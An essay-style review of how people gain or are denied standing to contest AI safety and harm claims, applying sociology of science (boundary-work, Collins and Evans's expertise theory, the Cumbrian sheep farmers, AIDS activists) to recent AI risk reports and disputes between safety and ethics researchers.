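# Who gets standing to contest claims about the safety and harms of AI systems

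## What standing means and how disputes over it are studied

In disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), a person has standing when others treat that person's objections as ones they must answer. These objections usually concern either safety claims (that a system's risks are low enough or adequately controlled) or harm claims (that a system is causing, or could cause, damage to people). Few listeners can check such claims themselves, so they judge the speaker as well as the claim. There are three competing views about whom they should listen to: people with the technical competence to assess the system, people who bear the harm or the risk, and people who are independent of the developer and have access to its evidence. Sociologists of science have studied older disputes of this kind for decades, and much of the vocabulary for describing disputes over AI comes from their work.

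In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left the AI developer Anthropic and publicly warned that AI poses an existential risk to humankind. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) introduced Coxon as a 27-year-old who had worked there "for all of four months", and put "AI researcher" in quotation marks. Bode also argued that the press's obsession with doomsday hides the failure of public-interest regulators. This may be a good argument, but it does not depend on Coxon's age. The four months are arguably relevant, since they limit what Coxon could have seen inside the company, but the age and the quotation marks only make Coxon seem less entitled to a reply.

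### Belief, an answer and a day in court

A person may be believed, get an answer or have a right to sue without having the other two. Standing does not require the listener to accept the claim. For example, a journal author has to reply to a referee's objection even if the author and editor both think the referee is mistaken. But a company may privately accept that a former contractor's complaint is correct and see no need to reply. Legal standing is the right to bring a particular case before a court, and judges decide it by their own tests. A tenant rejected by a screening program may pass those tests even if no engineer takes the complaint seriously, and a computer scientist whose criticism every developer has read and answered may have no case to bring.

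The parties to these disputes differ in what they know and what they stand to lose. Developers build the systems and hold most of the evidence about them. University researchers study the systems. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test a system or review the developer's evidence. Civil-society groups, such as rights groups, watchdogs and research nonprofits, are neither government bodies nor businesses. Affected people are those a system scores, watches or endangers, whether or not they know it. Governments fund, buy and regulate AI, and sometimes keep evidence secret.

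One person can belong to several of these groups. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) studied the rift between AI safety, which has concentrated on controlling highly capable systems, and AI ethics, which has concentrated on injustice and on harms already visible. Kasirzadeh works at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, a developer. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics, 77 of whom identified with more than one research area. People can describe someone with two affiliations as a company employee or a university researcher, depending on whether they want to discount or support that person's claims.

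### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the possibility that evidence could refute a theory. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to distinctive norms, such as organised scepticism. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people draw this line every day, as when a funding agency funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn asked how they do it and what they gain. He called the practice boundary-work, which means describing science or expertise in a way that places some people inside it and others outside. The speaker selects certain characteristics of scientists, such as their methods or values, and attributes them to science as a whole. Gieryn traced this practice through three historical cases.

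The physicist John Tyndall (1820–1893) lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British men of science had few posts and poor facilities. The clergy were an obstacle because they claimed authority over natural events, and the government asked them for national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. In Tyndall's native Ireland, the Catholic Church refused laymen's request to add the physical sciences to its university's curriculum. Engineers and craftsmen were also an obstacle, because many Britons believed they had produced the steam engine and the telegraph without help from scientists, which left little reason to pay for research.

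Tyndall justified science by its usefulness when he contrasted it with religion, but not when he contrasted it with the work of mechanics and engineers. In the first case he presented science as useful, empirical, sceptical of authority and free of emotion. He encouraged a proposal to make one hospital the object of national prayer and compare its death rates before and after, though nobody ran the experiment. In the second case he presented science as theoretical. He said that brewers had learned the conditions for good beer but could not explain why they worked. He also said that inventors wanted money while scientists wanted knowledge, and that science no more needed a practical justification than Homer's *Iliad* did.

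Each description addressed a particular difficulty. The prime minister William Gladstone often argued that industrialists could pay for research that would earn them profits. Science had a better claim on state funding if it also had cultural worth beyond profit. University places, research posts and public money were at stake. Gieryn calls this use of boundary-work "expansion", in which a profession claims authority over ground that another one holds. By 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million. Gieryn says only that Tyndall's ideology "seems to have improved" the fortunes of science, and the sequence of events supports little more than that. Tyndall also lost some contests. He was scientific adviser on lighthouses to the Board of Trade from 1866 to 1882, but the engineers' recommendations prevailed.

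In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh the people on the wrong side of the boundary called themselves scientists too. Phrenologists, following the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, held that the brain consists of separate organs, each tied to a mental faculty, and that the size of an organ measures the strength of its faculty. They therefore read character from the bumps on a skull. Their leading advocate in the city, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists and their allies attacked it on three grounds:

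- **Scope.** Combe claimed that phrenology could decide religious and political questions. The anatomists replied that a religious mission had corrupted the phrenologists' judgement of evidence.
- **Method.** Combe said that phrenology rested on experience like any other science, and critics called it too vague to test. The philosopher William Hamilton tested part of it anyway. Combe held that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women; Hamilton found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, which relied on the feel of the skull, so that exact measurements were beside the point.
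- **Who may judge.** Hamilton challenged Combe to produce a single practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already shown their contempt for it, and told audiences to observe nature for themselves.

The anatomists wanted to protect their reputations, keep peace with the Church, and preserve a division of labour in the university that gave them the body and left the mind to moral philosophers. Combe wanted the authority of science for social reforms, including a scheme to prepare prisoners for occupations that suited the shape of their heads. The anatomists won. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed debate on phrenological questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Gieryn calls this monopolisation. Physiological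 psychologists later took over some of Gall's ideas without admitting Combe to the scientific community, which suggests that the exclusion applied to Combe himself and not only to his doctrine.

In Gieryn's last case, scientists already had money and authority and wanted to keep governments from controlling their work. Officials in the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was using American science to build up its military. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a meeting of optical engineers in San Diego. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel with members from science, industry and government reported on the problem. It described the core of science as university research that seeks knowledge for its own sake and passes on theory and findings rather than instructions for building hardware. By that definition, very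 little of what the Soviet Union obtained came from science. The panel blamed espionage, illegal trade and legal purchases of equipment, and recommended in effect that the government leave most scientific communication alone.

Yet the same panel reminded legislators that American technological leadership depends on science, and that federal funding for universities had levelled off some fifteen years before. The panel thus presented basic research as close to technology when discussing funding, although it had presented it as remote from weapons when discussing control. Gieryn calls the argument that research is remote from weapons a protection of autonomy, because scientists keep control of their work by blaming people outside science for its consequences. The argument's success was uncertain, and by February 1983 the administration had begun a high-level review of ways to control the publication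 of sensitive papers.

Gieryn does not accuse scientists of bad faith. In his account, science is both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical, and scientists choose whichever true description serves their purpose. A critic in Rozenberg Quarterly finds this too kind to Tyndall. The critic argues that neither of Tyndall's boundaries would have held if he had explained as plainly as Gieryn does that science is all of these at once, so Tyndall told each audience half the truth and meant to deceive it. This is a fair complaint about Tyndall, but it weakens Gieryn's method less, because a researcher can trace what a description achieves without knowing whether the speaker is sincere.

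### Credibility contests

In the 1983 cases, Gieryn looked mostly at what scientists said. Gieryn's *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998) follows their claims into courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms, where people use mental "maps" of science and its neighbours to decide whom to believe. From disputes over cold fusion and organic farming, among others, Gieryn concluded that no stable criteria absolutely separate science from non-science. The book calls such a dispute a credibility contest, in which rival parties each publicly claim to be the ones worth believing. In *Credibility Contests*, Erikainen and Stewart (2020) point out that the rivals all tend to appeal to science, and so reinforce its authority even as they disagree about what it is. They read 290 news items from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic about home-made masks, hand sanitisers, tests and treatments. Journalists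 took part in that contest, because their coverage helped to settle which remedies and people looked legitimate.

*Beyond regulatory compression*, a study of health research regulation, lists the usual objections to a researcher's claim: it contradicts current theory, nobody can replicate the procedure, or the researcher acts from financial or political motives. Objections can also be ethical. *Animal research, ethical boundary‐work, and the geographies of veterinary expertise* reviews work on scientists who distinguish ethically legitimate research from the rest and count their own as legitimate.

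Judging by a handful of prominent texts, critics of people who warn of catastrophe from AI have moved over the past decade from attacking their credentials towards attacking their motives. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks said of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees that "they don't work in AI themselves". He said this mattered because people in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. Ford (2018), in *Architects of Intelligence*, wrote that none of the very prominent public figures who had weighed in were "actual AI experts". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records a narrower objection, that safety researchers who write no code are unqualified to judge.

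That line became harder to maintain as specialists joined in. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences; over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander was replying to critics with a different complaint, that AI companies issue warnings to advertise their products, distract from present harms or obtain rules that shut out competitors. Some critics face a similar charge. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social-media accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign, and answers that industry insiders and political groups are promoting those accounts. Alexander and Johnston are themselves parties to the dispute. Credentials also remain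 an issue. In Bode's treatment of Coxon, who did work in AI, the objection became that he was young and had not worked in it for long.

### Insiders and outsiders in machine learning

Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, applied boundary-work to machine learning. They started from what Merton called the insider doctrine, the idea that members of a group have privileged or even exclusive access to knowledge about it. Under this doctrine, a Black woman who studies racial bias in face recognition is an insider, but she is also an outsider because computer science has had few Black women and its inner circle has been hard for them to enter. Colleagues can therefore treat her experience as knowledge they lack, or as something that doesn't belong in a technical field.

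To find out who does research on machine learning and society, Tao and Varshney examined the records of 71,605 machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv in September 2020. Only 1,077 were also labeled as computers and society. Tao and Varshney used the 103,094 authors' names to estimate their gender and ethnicity, with a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The average score for "male" was 0.791 among authors with no societal papers and 0.726 among authors with only societal papers. The average score for "Black" was 0.057 in the first group and 0.071 in the second, and the average for "Hispanic" was 0.077 in the first and 0.097 in the second.

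Tao and Varshney acknowledge that names are a poor guide to gender or race, and the method tends to confuse Hispanic authors with white southern Europeans. The differences are also small and come mostly from the 1,904 people whose machine-learning papers were all societal. The 1,730 who had published both societal and other machine-learning papers looked much like the mainstream. They scored 0.777 for "male" and slightly lower than the mainstream for Black and Hispanic. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect people from other disciplines who posted an occasional paper, rather than the choices of machine-learning researchers.

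Tao and Varshney predicted that this double position would lead to either expulsion, in which mainstream machine learning cuts its connection with research on society and governance, or expansion, in which the field accepts knowledge that researchers draw from lived experience. They expected the societal work to change the field eventually, though perhaps not soon and not without a backlash, because it was growing and because machine learning needs to attract new people.

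Tao and Varshney's case study began in June 2020, when users noticed that a program for sharpening low-resolution photographs turned Black, Hispanic and Asian faces into white-looking ones. Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that the cause was training data made up mainly of pictures of white people, and that with a dataset from Senegal everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that such harms cannot be reduced to dataset bias and asked LeCun to "listen to us people from marginalized communities". Tao and Varshney read her reply as an attempt at expansion, and LeCun's position as a defence of a boundary that excludes lived experience. Google dismissed Gebru in December 2020, by their account partly because she was reluctant to withdraw a critical paper on large language models or remove the Google authors' names.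 Her superiors had objected that the paper included a decolonial perspective at the expense of technical remedies. Tao and Varshney classify the episode as boundary-work that tended towards expulsion.

The paper's interpretation of LeCun goes further than its evidence. The LeCun post it quotes makes a causal claim about one program and does not mention lived experience, and the paper notes that Gebru's earlier work also connected unwanted bias with datasets. Two episodes involving the same researcher within six months illustrate the theory well enough, but they are not enough to establish which future came about.

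Later evidence only partly fits either future. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics had not been pushed out of computing, with 2,959 papers against 2,874 on safety. But 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers (2,328 of 4,564) had used the vocabulary of both.

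Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers and classed 95.4% as "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics. But any paper that never addresses the other field gets the lowest engagement score, and a paper on a narrow technical problem has no reason to address it, so its silence is weak evidence that anyone has been denied standing. They expect disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics to surface as open confrontation, which accounted for 32 papers. The way researchers define AI safety can also exclude people, though less visibly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many safety researchers would agree that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, yet often speak and act as though some of those projects do not. Which definition they use affects whose concerns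 enter institutional discussions.

The survey by Bo and colleagues comes closest to addressing whose knowledge counts, although it covered research with human participants, a broader category than lived experience. Researchers in every discipline valued such studies more than they practised them, which suggests that their use is expanding. Technical researchers preferred them less than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated least across disciplines. One of the 17 interviewees, who wanted acceptance as a theorist, avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". Tao and Varshney had described this double position five years earlier. The sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because the team recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together.

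### Winning authority and being right

Studies of boundary-work can show how people win authority, but they leave open whether those people deserve it. Gieryn describes Hamilton's measurements and the anatomists' professional interests as parts of one contest. Both helped to exclude Combe, but the measurements were the better reason to exclude him. Phrenology's critics were right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character, and Combe's retreat to an "estimative" science protected a claim that had just failed a test. The anatomists would have worried just as much about the Church and university territory if Combe had been correct.

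People denied standing are sometimes right. During the 1854 cholera outbreak in London, the physician John Snow argued that water carried the disease. Believers in miasma, the theory that foul air spreads illness, tried to discredit him and rejected his maps as evidence. According to *Making sense of “alternative”, “complementary”, “unconventional” and “integrative” medicine*, Snow's theory would probably never have got a second look if he had not been a respected anaesthetist whose patients included Queen Victoria. People without an established reputation have had to get a hearing by other means, as AIDS activists did when they challenged the design of drug trials.

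A sociologist who studied only the rhetoric would have trouble telling Snow from Combe. Both disagreed with the experts of their day, and critics called both men's methods unsound. The difference lay in the cerebellum measurements and the cholera maps, and it became clear only when someone examined that evidence rather than the man. People who decide that an objector deserves no answer usually have to do so before anyone has examined the evidence.

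## The view that technical competence should decide who is heard

Governments often have to decide technical matters, such as whether a fuel is safe for aircraft, while specialists are still arguing about them. Collins and Evans (2002) based their case for competence on this fact in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. Somebody has to choose the experts before the decision, because it becomes clear whose claims have won only afterwards. They argued that this choice should depend on people's experience of the matter in question. They gave almost no weight to certificates, so their view gives outsiders more standing than most versions do, and gives eminent scientists less when they leave their own field.

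### Legitimacy and extension

By 2002 sociologists had spent three decades showing that experiments and theories alone do not end scientific disputes, and that people without scientific posts sometimes know things that official experts have missed. This work addressed what Collins and Evans call the problem of legitimacy. The public may reject technical decisions that a small circle of certified experts makes alone, so more people should be included. But nobody had said how far to widen the circle, which left a problem of extension. If scientists reason much as everyone else does, there is no obvious reason to deny anyone an equal say on whether a reactor is safe. Collins and Evans admitted that experts making pronouncements in secret were still the more pressing problem in practice, but they thought that a good reason for widening the circle should also show where to stop.

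Collins and Evans drew the line between specialists and everyone else, regardless of certificates. In the 1950s and 1960s it had run between scientists and the public, and later sociologists had nearly erased it. Collins and Evans started from the "core-set", the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a dispute, who may number only a dozen. Long experience and membership in the group that shares it distinguish these people from other scientists, not diplomas. So a person with equivalent experience and no diploma has as good a claim to join them, and a scientist from another field has no better claim than any other citizen.

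On this view, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had a point when he objected that Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees did not work in AI, because eminence in physics or astronomy would not give them special authority on the subject. But the same test applies to Brooks, since building robots does not obviously qualify him to judge catastrophic risk.

One commentator asked whether only trained gallery-goers could judge Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery had exhibited as art. Collins and Evans replied that artists make art to be experienced, so its audience has a right to interpret it, unlike the audience for gravitational-wave physics. Beyond that, they offered no proof and said candidly that they preferred a society in which people with experience of a specialism judge what is true within it. That preference will not persuade anyone who prefers a different society.

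Collins and Evans also had to explain how science could deserve special treatment when politics influences it. The historian Steven Shapin had shown that local politics affected what Edinburgh's scientists concluded about the brain during the dispute over phrenology. Collins and Evans pointed out that it would still have been wrong for those scientists to ask Edinburgh politicians how the brain is built, because even if political influence on research is unavoidable, that doesn't justify inviting more of it.

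### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and Evans based their categories on their own fieldwork. A sociologist who starts studying physicists has no expertise in physics, but may acquire interactional expertise after enough time among them. Interactional expertise is enough command of a field's language to discuss its work with specialists, without being able to do that work. Contributory expertise is enough skill to do it. The distinction is relevant to the complaint that AI safety researchers who write no code are unqualified to judge, because they may lack contributory expertise in programming and still understand the work well enough to question it.

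Some people have useful abilities outside these categories. The manager of a large physics project may never have worked on its detectors but may know from a related science what such work involves. A translator with interactional expertise in two fields can carry knowledge between them. Almost anyone can judge a claim by its consistency and by the speaker's record, honesty and interests, an ability Collins and Evans call discrimination.

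Collins and Evans's scheme is weakest at deciding which fields count. They exclude astrologers, even though astrologers have a skill that outsiders cannot easily imitate, because they say astrology is not continuous with the relevant sciences in the way that a sheep farmer's knowledge is continuous with radiation ecology. They concede that they have "almost nothing to say" about how to make this choice. That may matter little for astrology, since hardly anyone wants to consult astrologers about radiation. But in AI, people disagree about which fields are relevant, as when Timnit Gebru and Yann LeCun disagreed over whether biased training data explained the harm.

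Collins and Evans distinguish two grounds for taking part in a decision. People with a stake in the outcome have political rights, which they can exercise through a vote or survey, or delegate to a lawyer. Experts take part on merit. They must do so in person, because nobody can exercise another person's skill and the evidence keeps changing. A scientist may have both kinds of right, but expertise gives the scientist's view extra weight only on technical questions.

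Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) state in *Expertise revisited, Part II* that in a democracy the political side always takes priority, so this view is not a case for rule by experts. A government may reject the experts' advice, as long as it does not misrepresent what they said or how far they agreed.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In 1986 the Chernobyl nuclear accident in the Soviet Union spread radioactive fallout as far as the Cumbrian fells, hills in north-west England where farmers graze sheep. The British authorities imposed restrictions that badly affected the farmers. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how the farmers and the government's scientists dealt with each other. The farmers knew a lot about their sheep's habits and how rainwater behaves on the fells, which was relevant to limiting the contamination. They also lived near Sellafield, a nuclear site built soon after the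 Second World War, so they had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grass. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

Collins and Evans read Wynne's study as a meeting of two small groups of specialists, only one of which had certificates. Many other readers took it as evidence that the public has scientific expertise, but Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert. They call the farmers "experience-based experts". They think the farmers' contributory expertise exceeded the scientists' in some respects, and that the farmers should have been part of the core-set.

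A thought experiment separates this claim from the farmers' rights as owners. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. Most of the rights that come with a stake in the sheep would have passed to the financiers, but the scientists would still have needed the farmers, because the financiers would have known nothing useful about sheep.

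The farmers did not need to become fluent in radiation science. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge if only one of them learns to talk to the other, and in this case it should have been the scientists. Failing that, the farmers could have used an intermediary, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. AIDS activists in San Francisco had to learn the language of the science before researchers let them take part.

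The rereading gives the farmers a stronger claim to be heard than sympathy would, because the scientists who ignored them made a technical mistake. On the same reading, people who were only potential consumers of the sheep keep their political rights, but the scientists have no duty to treat their views as evidence.

Collins and Evans also wanted to show that their test could narrow participation. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that this should convince them. Other experts noticed that the board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon. The wheels might have dug into the ground and worsened the impact. There were also no rails beyond the point of impact, where they could have pierced the flask.

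In December of that year, American agencies crashed a remote-controlled Boeing 720 to test a kerosene designed to reduce fires. Fire destroyed most of the aircraft, and newspapers declared the fuel a failure. Specialists knew that the crash had been more severe than planned, that a steel pylon had entered an engine, and that some passengers could have escaped.

Collins and Evans conclude that experts alone should have interpreted these tests, as long as they included experts from environmental and safety groups. The two crashes show that watching a test is not enough to understand it, but they are weaker evidence that the public had too much say, at least in the case of the flask. The organisation that staged the flask test chose what viewers would see and told them what to conclude, and Collins and Evans note that viewers seem to have found the chairman unconvincing anyway.

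Scientists do sometimes welcome experts without formal qualifications. When the biologist Jacques Benveniste reported results that seemed to support homeopathy, his critics brought in stage magicians, who know how people are deceived. Collins and Evans could not decide whether this was a sensible use of specialist experience or a way to avoid the slow work of testing the claim. Either way, the critics accepted the magicians' help despite their own professional pride. But the magicians were helping scientists reject an unwelcome claim, whereas the farmers were telling scientists that they had missed something.

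### Who decides what the question is

The journal that published the argument printed several replies in 2003, including Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* and Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?*. Both critics chiefly objected that experts cannot be left to decide what the question is, which has to be settled before anyone can pick the right experts. In his subtitle, Wynne attacks "propositionalism", the habit of treating public disputes as disagreements about whether some statement of fact is true.

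Wynne (2008) restated his disagreement with Collins and Evans in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*. He had mainly been arguing that ordinary people are often concerned about something else, such as whether they can trust an institution they depend on, and not that they know more than scientists think. If officials call a dispute a "risk issue", they assume that people care only about risk, so anyone who disagrees with the risk scientists appears to be ignorant of the science. Knowledge can fail by being false or by being irrelevant to what is at stake, and in Wynne's view Collins and Evans treat irrelevance as if it were only a kind of falsehood.

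The case of the sheep farmers looks different from this position. Many of them suspected that Sellafield as well as Chernobyl had contaminated their land, while the authorities blamed Chernobyl alone. Wynne interviewed one farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield. Blaming the site would have put the farmer at odds with neighbours who depended on it for their living, but farmers he knew from further away did blame it. He knew he was torn between the two groups. A seat among the experts on sheep ecology would not have resolved this conflict, because it did not come from a lack of expertise.

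Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, explains how experts can settle a political question without seeming to. Methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis make it hard for people to be heard unless they can put their objections in those terms. Experts also decide what counts as objective analysis, without public debate. For example, toxicologists spent years refining tests that assumed people are exposed to one chemical at a time, although in ordinary life they are exposed to many. Jasanoff did not think that inviting the public to take part would be enough, because people may be brought in too late to consider alternatives or find that the rules of discussion exclude their point.

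Collins and colleagues concede much of this in their reply. They now distinguish political framing, in which political actors choose the question, from technical formulation, in which experts decide what kinds of expertise the question requires. The scientists in Cumbria had treated their problem as a matter of radioactive half-lives, soils and vegetation. If they had formulated it as the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, they would have seen that they needed the farmers. On this account, excluding the farmers was a technical error that better technical judgement could have corrected.

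Objectors can confuse the two steps as well. Campaigners stopped an oil installation, the Brent Spar, from being disposed of at sea, although all parties to the technical debate eventually agreed that this would have done less ecological damage. Collins and colleagues accept that people may want the sea kept pure whatever the ecological result. They object only when someone presents this wish as a finding about pollution.

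Evans and Plows, in *Discriminating Citizens*, come closer to the critics' position. They argue that a debate among experts is not the best place to decide whether the experts are asking the right question. They would leave that decision to the wider political process, helped by citizens' juries that hear opposing specialists and then give a judgement. In their view, jurors should start with no strong opinions or special knowledge, because anyone already committed is closer to an expert than to an ordinary citizen. Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops illustrates the difficulty of relying on volunteers. Most of its roughly 670 meetings drew people who had chosen to come, and their views differed from those of 77 people the organisers had recruited to reflect the population.

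By this stage both sides agree that experts should not choose the question alone, but they disagree about whether anyone can separate the question from the science in practice. Wynne thinks that the two shape each other, and that officials then present the mixture to the public as pure science. The separation works well enough when everyone shares an aim. Collins and colleagues assume that nobody wanted the sheep to stay radioactive for longer than necessary, and their account of the farmers is convincing for that problem. It explains much less about Sellafield's responsibility, which the official account had ruled out.

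Collins and colleagues admit that politicians, lay people and experts themselves choose the wrong experts. To correct bad formulations, they propose a mixed body of specialists and suitably informed social scientists, whom they call "the Owls" because owls can turn their heads to look both ways. Gieryn would call this expansion, because sociologists are claiming authority over a decision that scientists used to make. That does not make the proposal wrong, but someone would still have to choose the Owls and could also choose badly.

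### Experts on AI risk

No degree or licence certifies a person as an expert on AI risk. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026, examines how people establish such expertise without one. It analyses selected safety experiments, maps who publishes with whom, and studies job advertisements. The experiments make speculative dangers concrete, for instance by putting a system under stress or producing a single example to prove that some behaviour is possible. Researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. The advertisements describe suitable candidates for work that employers cannot yet define. The paper treats this ambiguity as useful because it lets universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and ideas.

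This resembles a core-set, in that experience and contacts matter more than a certificate. But the farmers had handled sheep on contaminated land, whereas nobody has experience of an AI system that has permanently escaped human control. Researchers who build a small model of that danger have contributory expertise in the experiment. How far their expertise extends to the danger itself depends on how well the experiment represents it, and critics outside the field may be able to help assess that.

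The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), combines several ways of choosing experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it and had ultimate responsibility for it. The 33 writers under him came mostly from universities, research institutes and non-profits. None is listed under a company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. However, the list gives only one affiliation for each writer, so Atoosa Kasirzadeh appears under Carnegie Mellon University, with no mention of a post at Google DeepMind.

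More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which could give technical feedback but did not control the text. Senior researchers, 18 companies and about 30 civil-society organisations also reviewed drafts. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered all these comments and adopted those they thought appropriate. Five of the organisations listed as civil-society reviewers, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had someone on the writing team, so the two groups were less independent of each other than their separate titles suggest.

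The report's scope shows how framing affects who counts as an expert. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio said they did so after extensive consultation, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader remit. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves a specialist in biased screening programs with much less to contribute, without anyone having to question that specialist's competence. The series grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where governments named human rights, fairness and privacy as well as frontier risks, so their declaration alone did not determine the narrower scope.

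For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from several countries in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, ranging from discrimination to weapons. They used a three-round Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers in later rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to high-status colleagues, so reputation affects who gets onto the panel but should matter little after that.

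The panel judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. Five risks stayed above 10% even assuming practical safeguards. One was environmental harm, which Bengio and colleagues had left out. Two groups of experts can therefore differ on what deserves attention because they were asked different questions.

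The Delphi study and the international report are also not independent. Six of the report's 33 writers, including Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, co-wrote the paper by Saeri and colleagues, and many of that paper's co-authors had served on the panel. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. Some panel members may have worked for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. The five researchers who ran the study declared no such interests and reported the panel's answers only in aggregate.

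Some of the panel's answers were not technical, either. Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for each risk, and defined responsibility to include who *should* deal with it. The panel put most of this responsibility on AI developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Experts may know which actors can reduce a risk, but by Collins and Evans's own division, citizens should decide who ought to do so. The rating form also had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, so panel members had to adapt the column for human rights, and several said that their scores reflected doubts about the framing. This is a small example of Jasanoff's point about concerns that do not fit an expert method.

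### Expertise and accuracy

Collins and Evans asked why anyone should value scientists' advice if scientists have no special access to the truth. They did not claim that experts are usually right. Martin Fleischmann, one of the two chemists who announced cold fusion in 1989, knew the subject far better than most of the people who dismissed it, but he still believed in it after the scientific community had rejected it. A member of the public who followed the consensus did better than one who followed the most experienced individual. Collins and Evans also observe that scientists at the centre of a dispute tend to be less certain than those who only read about it, so a confident statement about AI risk may come from someone who is not close to the research.

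There is less consensus to follow on the largest AI risks, which makes a record of accurate forecasts more valuable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to human survival that included both subject specialists and forecasters with good track records. Saeri and colleagues cite it for an estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. Nobody can score that estimate yet, so it cannot show whether specialists judge the danger better than skilled forecasters do. Shorter-term questions can test both groups sooner, but someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores may still be a poor judge of extinction risk.

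The Delphi estimates will be easier to check because they run only to late 2030. If, without new safeguards, 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then and the other six at least 5%, then on average at least two of the 24 should do so. But one disaster could count under several risks, and people would argue about whether AI had caused it. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

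## The view that people who bear the harm or risk should be heard

The Cumbrian sheep farmers could ask for a hearing because of what they knew and because of what they stood to lose. People who want officials and engineers to listen to those a technology affects often treat these reasons as one, although they lead to different conclusions. If the reason for listening is to get the facts right, it applies only when affected people know something that specialists have missed. The other argument is that nobody should expose people to a risk without giving them a say, even if they know far less than the specialists.

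### How AIDS activists gained a hearing

People with AIDS in the United States made the first argument with unusual success. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) studies how activists with little scientific training came to influence clinical trials. Collins and Evans would object to the phrase "lay expertise", but not to treating the activists as experts.

In the mid-1980s, AIDS activists demanded faster approval of experimental drugs and set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven ones. By the end of the decade they had realised that faster approval would achieve little when there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and a similar number at NIH in 1990. Officials took notice, but activists could not use a demonstration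 to explain what was wrong with a particular trial's entry rules. Epstein describes four tactics they used to gain enough credibility for researchers to consider their explanations.

They began by learning the language of the field. Mark Harrington, a leading member of the protest group ACT UP in New York, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high, understood none of it, and read it about ten times. Activists typically started with the protocol, the written plan of a trial that patients had been asked to join, and then learned the biology behind it.

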